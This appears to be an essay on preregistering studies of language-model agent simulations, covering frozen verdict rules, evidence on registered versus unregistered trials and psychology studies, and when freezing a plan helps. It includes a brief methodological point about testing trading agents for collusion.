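Seven of Zhu's fourteen main predictions held, four failed and three were "split". Zhu gave ten of them a numerical confidence, averaging 60 percent, so about six of those ten should have held. Five did and one was split, which suggests Zhu's confidence was about right.

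"Split" means that the general claim held but the predicted range did not. In one such case, the predicted share was 4 to 8 percent, and the average was 12.6 percent. A stricter reader would count this as a failure. Zhu avoided this ambiguity elsewhere by predicting the direction and the size of a difference separately. The prediction about direction held, but the one about size failed. Researchers can separate predictions this way throughout a plan, so that nobody has to decide afterwards how much of a prediction came true.

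Researchers who add data after a verdict should also report the results of each stage separately. *Gubernaut* added a fourth model family after its verdict. Each model wrote replies and judged the replies of every model, so the first three families gave nine combinations and the fourth added seven. The headline result, that the regulated agents were calmer in 15 of 16 combinations, combines both stages. Reporting the nine and the seven separately would let readers see what the original plan had established before anyone chose the extra model.

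### Reading the verdicts

Qian's amended plan produced these results:

| Prediction | Frozen requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences in growth equal differences in information (the *gap law*) | Within 0.05 nats for every pair | Largest deviation 0.0457 | Pass |
| Extra agents add less and less to a group's growth | No violation above 0.03 nats | Largest violation 0.019 | Pass |
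| Two signals that are useless alone are informative together | At least 0.347 nats | 0.621 | Pass |
| No group's growth exceeds the uncertainty in the world | At most 0.02 nats over | None over | Pass |
| Wealth follows information in a live market | At least 4 of 5 seeds | 4 | Pass |
| Clones with the same signal end equally rich | Gap of at most 10 percent in at least 4 of 5 seeds | 2 | Fail |
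| Drift is proportional to V × g / γ | At least 6 of 9 conditions eligible | 0 | Cannot answer |
| The incentive is a stronger lever than the bonus | Effects above a noise floor | Floor undefined | Inconclusive |

These passes differ greatly in what they show. The check on the group growth limit tests only the code, because no set of replies could have made it fail. With eight equally likely outcomes, an agent that stakes everything on the right one at fair odds of 7 to 1 multiplies its money by eight, a growth of ln 8, or 2.079 nats. This is the most it can grow, because no probability can exceed 1.

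The gap law passed by only 0.0043 nats on data from the rerun, so fresh replies could reverse the result. How strict the band is also depends on the size of the effect. A tolerance of 0.05 nats is strict if a law predicts differences of 1 nat, but loose if it predicts differences of 0.1 nats.

In all four arrangements used for this test, Qian had given the agents equally informative signals, so the law predicted no difference in growth between perfect agents. Only one agent's measured information departed from the design, at 1.301 nats instead of 1.386, so the law predicted that this agent's growth would trail that of the other two by 0.085. The largest deviation comes from the same arrangement and must involve this agent, because the other two matched the theory exactly. This deviation is more than half the size of the only difference the law predicted.

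The measured gap in growth differed from the prediction by 0.0457 nats, so it must have been about 0.040 or 0.131 nats. If it was 0.040, a rival theory in which information makes no difference to growth would also have fallen within the band. Qian's conclusion that knowledge sets earnings "to the millinat", or a thousandth of a nat, claims far more precision than this test can support. The live market, where agents did have unequal information, is better evidence that information matters, because the best-informed agent ended with at least 99.9 percent of the wealth in every seed.

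Qian suggests that the clones ended unequal because agents staked everything, so one unlucky bet eliminated a clone for good. This idea is exploratory, and it can't be the whole explanation, because in both scored seeds that missed the limit, the poorer clone still held at least a quarter of the wealth at the end. Qian let the failure stand and left a market with more cautious betting for a separate experiment.

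### Why "cannot answer" has to come first

No condition kept its agents spread out enough to be eligible for testing the scaling law. If Qian had invented the verdict "cannot answer" at that point, a sceptic could fairly have objected that the theory had failed and its author had changed the rules. But the eligibility criteria were already public, so readers can check that they would also have applied to a favourable result.

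The frozen rule also set a standard for refutation. A "clean negative" required agents that responded to the levers, a deviation larger than the noise, and an alternative law that fitted the data well and stayed stable when any one condition was left out. Everything else was "cannot answer", and the author had to name the unmet requirement and explain what would resolve it.

This verdict can protect a bad theory if the eligibility conditions are so strict that no experiment meets them. Tests of the scaling law have now ended in "cannot answer" three times. In the first attempt with a small model, the signal was 2.63 times the noise, but the plan required 3. In the second, the agents stayed scattered at random. Qian now calls the law "retired, not falsified", and accepts that an experiment that deliberately kept agents spread out would test a modified theory. This seems a fair place to stop,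 because nobody has either refuted the law or found a population of language-model agents to which it applies.

### Letting frozen code reach the verdict

Turning the estimates into a conclusion can go wrong even when the estimates are sound. In *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent carried out the whole analysis 20 times, from the research design to the written conclusion.

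Alizadeh and colleagues also varied the prompt. Giving the agents a researcher's prior views shifted some of their methods but had no meaningful effect on their estimates or conclusions. A prompt that openly asked for confirmation substantially changed Claude Code's conclusions, without a comparable change in its estimates. It had little effect on Codex.

This can happen partly because each run produces so many estimates. Under the standard prompt, Claude Code's plans implied about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran 53 on average. About 77 percent of the estimates were compatible with no effect, 19 percent were significantly negative and 4 percent were significantly positive. A writer could truthfully report that most estimates showed no significant effect, or that significant negative effects outnumbered positive ones nearly five to one.

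A frozen program removes this choice. For example, it might return "supported" only if at least four of six named estimates are negative and significant. The plan has to name the six, because an analyst with 53 estimates could otherwise choose six after seeing the results. Researchers should print the program's verdict unchanged in the abstract. Qian's abstract presents the betting experiment as a confirmation and the population experiment as a negative result, but it omits the frozen rule's verdict for the study as a whole. That verdict was "cannot answer", and it appears only later in the paper.

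The program can also contradict the written plan, as Qian's did when it failed to exclude data with too many unreadable replies. Qian followed the text and corrected the code. The plan should state in advance which of the two takes priority, since a researcher who finds the conflict after the runs may already know which one gives the better result.

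## What freezing achieves, what it costs and when to do without it

The case for freezing so far rests on what researchers could adjust without it. Evidence on whether freezing changes results comes mainly from medicine and psychology, where researchers have registered enough studies to compare with unregistered ones.

### Registered and unregistered studies

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared ordinary psychology papers with *Registered Reports*, which journals accept based on the plan, before anyone knows the results.

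Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared effect sizes after converting them to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, paired each of 193 preregistered psychology studies with an unregistered one on a related topic from the same year. They excluded Registered Reports.

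| Measure | Registered | Not registered |
|---|---|---|
| Heart trials with a significant benefit (Kaplan and Irvin) | 2 of 25 (8 percent) | 17 of 30 (57 percent) |
| Papers whose first hypothesis found support (Scheel and colleagues) | 44 percent of 71 | 96 percent of 152 |
| Median correlation (Schäfer and Schwarz) | 0.16 in 89 studies | 0.36 in 684 studies |
| Average share of positive results (van den Akker and colleagues) | 69 percent | 68 percent |

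The heart trials show the largest drop, and Kaplan and Irvin found a plausible explanation for it. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as their main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) could have reported a benefit, which is close to the old rate.

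But in this sample, all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so other changes around 2000, such as a shortage of effective new drugs, could have contributed. Of the 25 later trials, 18 received their first funding before 2000, the year the registry opened. For most of the later trials, then, registration could have fixed the main outcome before publication, but not before the project began.

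Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because nearly all of them get published, so publication bias, the tendency to publish positive results and leave the rest unpublished, is unlikely to explain the drop. The philosopher Maziarz (2026) nevertheless cites these trials in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* as evidence that registries reduced publication bias.

Registered Reports combine a frozen plan with a promise to publish, so Scheel and colleagues' comparison can't separate their effects. Researchers may also choose this format for claims they already doubt.

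In Schäfer and Schwarz's sample, 55 percent of the preregistered studies were replications, which tend to find smaller effects even without preregistration. The gap in effect size came mainly from studies that compared different groups of people (0.12 with preregistration, 0.34 without) and was much smaller in studies that measured the same people repeatedly (0.31 with, 0.38 without). *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* did not reproduce the gap, but its sample contained only seven preregistered studies.

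Van den Akker and colleagues expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results and smaller effects, but found no clear sign of either. The average effect was 0.29 with preregistration and 0.36 without, a difference that chance could explain. Vaccaro lists a 2024 paper by van den Akker and colleagues as evidence for smaller effects and more null results, but this matched comparison doesn't support that. It doesn't rule out an effect either, because its 99 percent interval, converted to percentages, allows a true share of positive results in preregistered studies from about 55 to 79 percent.

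The matched studies did differ in planning. Of the preregistered studies, 55 percent included a calculation of the sample size needed to detect an effect, compared with 23 percent of the others. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others.

In other fields, preregistered studies mostly seem to report fewer positive findings. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found that 81 percent of 26 preregistered studies had at least one significant result, compared with 97 percent of 489 others. Parapsychology is especially informative because most scientists expect its true effects to be zero, so a significant result there is probably a false alarm. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that an early form of Registered Report in that field produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles.

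### What these comparisons leave open

In all of these comparisons, researchers or their funders decided who registered. Conscientious researchers may be more likely both to register a study and to run it well. Schäfer and Schwarz suggest that some researchers may register when they expect a small effect and want to be sure of publishing it. The figures therefore can't show how much of any difference registration caused.

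Weak plans could also hide a real benefit of preregistration. *The effectiveness of preregistration* is van den Akker and colleagues' plan for a related project that supplied some of the data for the matched comparison. They score five parts of a study, including the data collection and the statistical model. Each part gets 0 to 2 points for how exactly the plan fixes it, but gets zero if the researchers didn't follow the plan.

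They cite a study by Claesen and colleagues that found undisclosed deviations in almost all the preregistered papers it examined in one psychology journal. Maziarz, citing the same study, says that only 7 percent of the papers deviated, but also that just one of 27 papers disclosed every deviation. The 7 percent is probably the share that followed their plans.

An agent study can do better on both counts because much of its plan can be written as code. Frozen code for the referee and the estimator leaves little to interpret, and a launch gate can check that this code produced the results. But researchers can easily rehearse a simulation before they register it. Evidence from medicine and psychology could therefore understate or overstate the benefit for simulations.

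Nobody appears to have run a controlled test of preregistration on agent simulations. Vaccaro's 2,430 anchoring specifications show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, but not whether freezing a plan would have made the result more accurate.

Such a test would be feasible. An organiser could build a world in which conditions A and B differ only in name, ask many teams whether they differ, and require a randomly chosen half to freeze a plan first. If 20 percent of the unrestricted teams and 5 percent of the teams with frozen plans reported a difference, about 75 teams in each group would be enough to detect the gap between those rates four times in five. The organiser could then repeat the test in a world where A beats B at only one of ten payoffs, and count how many reports mention the other nine.

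### An experiment that costs a dollar

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, doubt that registering simulation studies of AI agents is worthwhile. Vaccaro quotes them as saying that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes researchers more likely to search for favourable settings, and that registration hinders this search as cost once did.

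Vaccaro compares this with meta-analysis, where reanalysing published studies takes very few resources and researchers now widely endorse registering their plans in the PROSPERO database. The comparison shows that other researchers whose analyses also take few resources have seen a need for registration, but not that registration improved their work.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* concludes that ordinary registration can't protect the analysis, because researchers can cheaply rerun a released model whenever they like.

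Horton and colleagues are largely right about lucky seeds, because readers can detect them by repeating the study for a dollar. But readers can't detect a favourable choice of payoff or prompt by repeating the study with the same payoff and prompt.

For the same reason, publishing the code isn't enough. Vaccaro distinguishes reproducibility, which means getting the same result from the same code, from credibility, which depends on how the author arrived at that code. Readers could in principle test the other settings themselves, but this quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a reader suspects that the author chose among ten payoffs, six prompts and three models. With 20 runs in each of two conditions, testing all 180 combinations takes 7,200 runs, or about $8,200 at the price of a run in Qian's population experiment, whereas the author may have stopped at the first combination that worked.

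A more awkward objection is that researchers can explore first and write the plan afterwards. Vaccaro's template includes the history of the pilot, and Vaccaro argues that an auditable record makes lying riskier. This only partly answers the objection for simulations, because researchers can rehearse on a private machine without leaving a public trace. Still, a plan helps honest researchers even if nobody checks it, because they have to choose a threshold before they know which one would favour their hypothesis.

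Critics also point out that any single frozen setting is arbitrary. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and suggests freezing a set of settings, along with a rule for combining their results. The rule matters as much as the set. In the invented study, A beats B by 60 points at one of ten payoffs and equals it at the other nine, so the average gap is 6 points but the median gap is zero. A researcher who picks the rule after seeing the results can report either a small advantage or none.

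On exploration, Vaccaro replies that researchers can still report surprises if they label them exploratory. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) gives this drawback more weight, arguing that preregistration reduces harm but slows scientific progress. It proposes letting researchers reclassify a registered study as exploratory. These labels will work only if reviewers accept exploratory papers, because otherwise authors will have a reason to present their surprises as predictions.

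### Honest plans that contradict each other

Maziarz argues that even a perfect plan, followed exactly, would not solve the replication crisis. Journals reward results that differ from what others have published, and results often depend on small choices of design and analysis. Research teams therefore have an incentive to register designs that they expect to produce something new, which Maziarz calls *pre-hacking*. For example, a drug company can register a trial that enrols only the patients most likely to benefit. As teams do this, the literature accumulates careful, preregistered studies that contradict each other.

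Agent simulations are very vulnerable to this problem. Two teams could freeze different persona formats from the two that Ye and colleagues compared, follow their plans exactly and publish opposite conclusions about how cooperative GPT-5.2 is. Neither team would need a pilot to choose the format that gave the result it wanted, because someone who has worked with a model for months may already know how it reacts to each one.

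Deriving constants from the rules of the simulated world helps to set payoffs and cut-offs, but the rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma don't determine how to write a persona.

This is a strong argument against expecting registration to fix a whole field, but a much weaker one against freezing a particular study. Maziarz accepts that registration can make individual results more credible, and mentions remedies such as concentrating on effects large enough to appear under any reasonable design and analysing many specifications at once. Analysing many specifications is far easier with AI agents than with people, because a researcher can add five persona formats to the plan without recruiting anyone.

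The set should cover the design as well as the statistics. Holzmeister and colleagues, cited by Maziarz, pooled 19 earlier social science projects and found that differences in design changed effect sizes about as much as differences in analysis.

### Which studies gain most

Siepe and colleagues argue in *Why, when, and how to (or not to) preregister a simulation study* (preprint, January 2026) that preregistration is useful mainly because it shows which conditions the researchers considered and why. Readers can then judge whether the results support the conclusions. They think late-phase studies of mature methods tend to benefit more than early-phase studies of new ones.

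Preregistration suits a mature simulated world better than a new one. Researchers exploring a new world will change it repeatedly and would have to amend any plan just as often. In a mature world, they know what to fix in advance, and readers are more likely to rely on the results. This argument comes from work on simulations that test statistical methods, but it carries over reasonably well to simulations of AI agents.

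Even an early-phase paper that introduces a method or a simulated world needs a frozen comparison if it also claims that something in it beats the alternatives. The invented method AINET was at the earliest phase, and Pawel and colleagues could still make it appear to beat its rivals. Lange and colleagues (2025) point out that one study can have both exploratory and confirmatory parts, so researchers can freeze the comparison and leave the rest open.

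Applied to agent simulations, this gives different advice for different kinds of study.

Researchers taking a first look at a new simulated world can do without a frozen plan. They should have the code automatically record every setting they try, including those they abandon, and publish the list. This provides much of the benefit that Siepe and colleagues describe with almost no extra work, but a pattern found this way still doesn't count as a successful prediction.

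A researcher comparing models needs no hypothesis about which one will win, but should freeze the list of models, the prompts, the reply limits and the referee. Zang's two DeepSeek models swapped ranks when the reasoning limit changed. The plan should also specify what to do if a provider releases a new version halfway through.

**A test of a quantitative law.** Freezing helps this kind of study a great deal, because the theory gives exact predictions and researchers can easily explain away a near miss. But an exploratory run in the same world should come first. Qian's law was precise enough to freeze, but nobody yet knew whether the agents would stay spread out with both levers on, and it turned out that they didn't.

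*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* would limit preregistration to research where people can tolerate little risk, and the clearest case is research meant to inform a safety decision. The convenient result there may well be a null one. A company that wants to release trading agents would like to find that they don't collude, and could search for settings in which they don't. Maziarz calls the same practice in other fields *null-hacking*.

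The verdict rule for such a study should require evidence that any collusion is below a stated rate, because failing to detect collusion doesn't show that it is rare. If none of 100 independent runs shows collusion, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. A verdict of "cannot answer" should not count as reassurance, and an outside group should run the frozen package.

### Other safeguards

Preregistration is one of several ways to make a result more trustworthy, and they guard against different problems.

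| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh seeds | Findings that depend on lucky draws | Payoffs, prompts or models that favour the claim |
| Held-out scenarios | Prompts and payoffs that work only in the scenarios used for development | Bias in how the researcher wrote all the scenarios |
| Reporting all specifications | Silence about unfavourable settings | Which settings belong in the set, and how to summarise them |
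| Independent replication | Coding mistakes and unstated habits, if the second team builds its own version | Shared assumptions; a team that reruns the original code also inherits its bugs |
| Registered Report | Changes made after seeing results, and journals that reject null findings | Rehearsals before submission, and findings that hold only at the frozen setting |

Vaccaro notes that agent experiments usually lack the held-out data that conventional machine learning relies on heavily, because the experiment is itself the evaluation. Researchers can often create some, though. They might write 40 negotiation scenarios, develop the prompts on 20 and hold out the other 20. If A beats B by 30 points in the first 20 and by 12 in the held-out 20, then 12 is the fairer estimate for scenarios of this kind. Running the first 20 again with fresh seeds would probably have given about 30 again. The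 held-out scenarios lose their value once the researcher sees the result, changes the prompt and tests on them again.

When there are few defensible specifications, running and reporting all of them can replace much of a frozen plan, because the researcher cannot then hide the unfavourable results. The researcher can still choose which result to emphasise in the abstract, so it helps to freeze how the results will be summarised.

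In a guide to preregistration, Binney and colleagues rank its forms by strength. Uploading a plan to a repository is the lightest and most flexible form. Publishing the protocol as a separate paper adds peer review. A Registered Report is the strongest form because the review takes place before the study begins.

This strength can come with a long delay, which is a problem in a field where models change quickly. The preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues examined took an average of 258 days from submission to acceptance. Those studies had ordinary reviews after the results were in, but if a review before the first run took even half as long, the provider could withdraw the model before the study began.

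### Time and mistakes

Pawel and colleagues acknowledge that registering a protocol adds work and may lower the chance of publication, though they expect it to save some work later. In the matched comparison, preregistered studies took no longer to review than the others and received slightly more citations. But that sample contains only published papers, so it can't show how many preregistered studies journals rejected.

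The more serious drawback is that researchers can freeze a mistake. Vaccaro accepts that a strict plan will sometimes force researchers to report an analysis they now think is inferior. In their own study, for example, Van den Akker and colleagues had planned to include predictions of no effect when counting positive results, then realised that this made the comparison with unregistered studies unfair. They left those predictions out and added one sentence reporting that the registered analysis led to the same conclusion.

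Freezing a plan can do more harm when the plan affects what data researchers collect. If they freeze a reply limit that cuts off half the answers, or payoffs at which every agent behaves identically, no later analysis will recover the missing information.

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, adds that registering a procedure may make researchers more committed to it. In the invented promise game, a researcher who registered the share of promises kept might keep treating it as the main result even after finding that the public record had led most agents to stop making promises.

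Rubin also disagrees with Vaccaro about deviations from the plan, which Vaccaro considers acceptable if researchers disclose and justify them. Rubin argues that preregistration helps readers judge how severe a test was only if the researchers treat the plan as fixed. A test is severe if a false claim would probably have failed it. If researchers can adjust the plan after seeing the data, readers can't tell how likely a false claim was to pass, because different data might have led to a different adjustment. An amendment that doesn't depend on the results largely avoids this problem.

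Rubin argues that researchers should register a fixed test only when they are confident that nothing unforeseen will upset it, perhaps after extensive testing of their assumptions. Such testing can take years with human participants, but in a simulation researchers can do much of it in days with scripted agents and a small pilot. Researchers who can't yet write a plan they would be willing to keep should therefore usually spend more time on these trials before they freeze anything.
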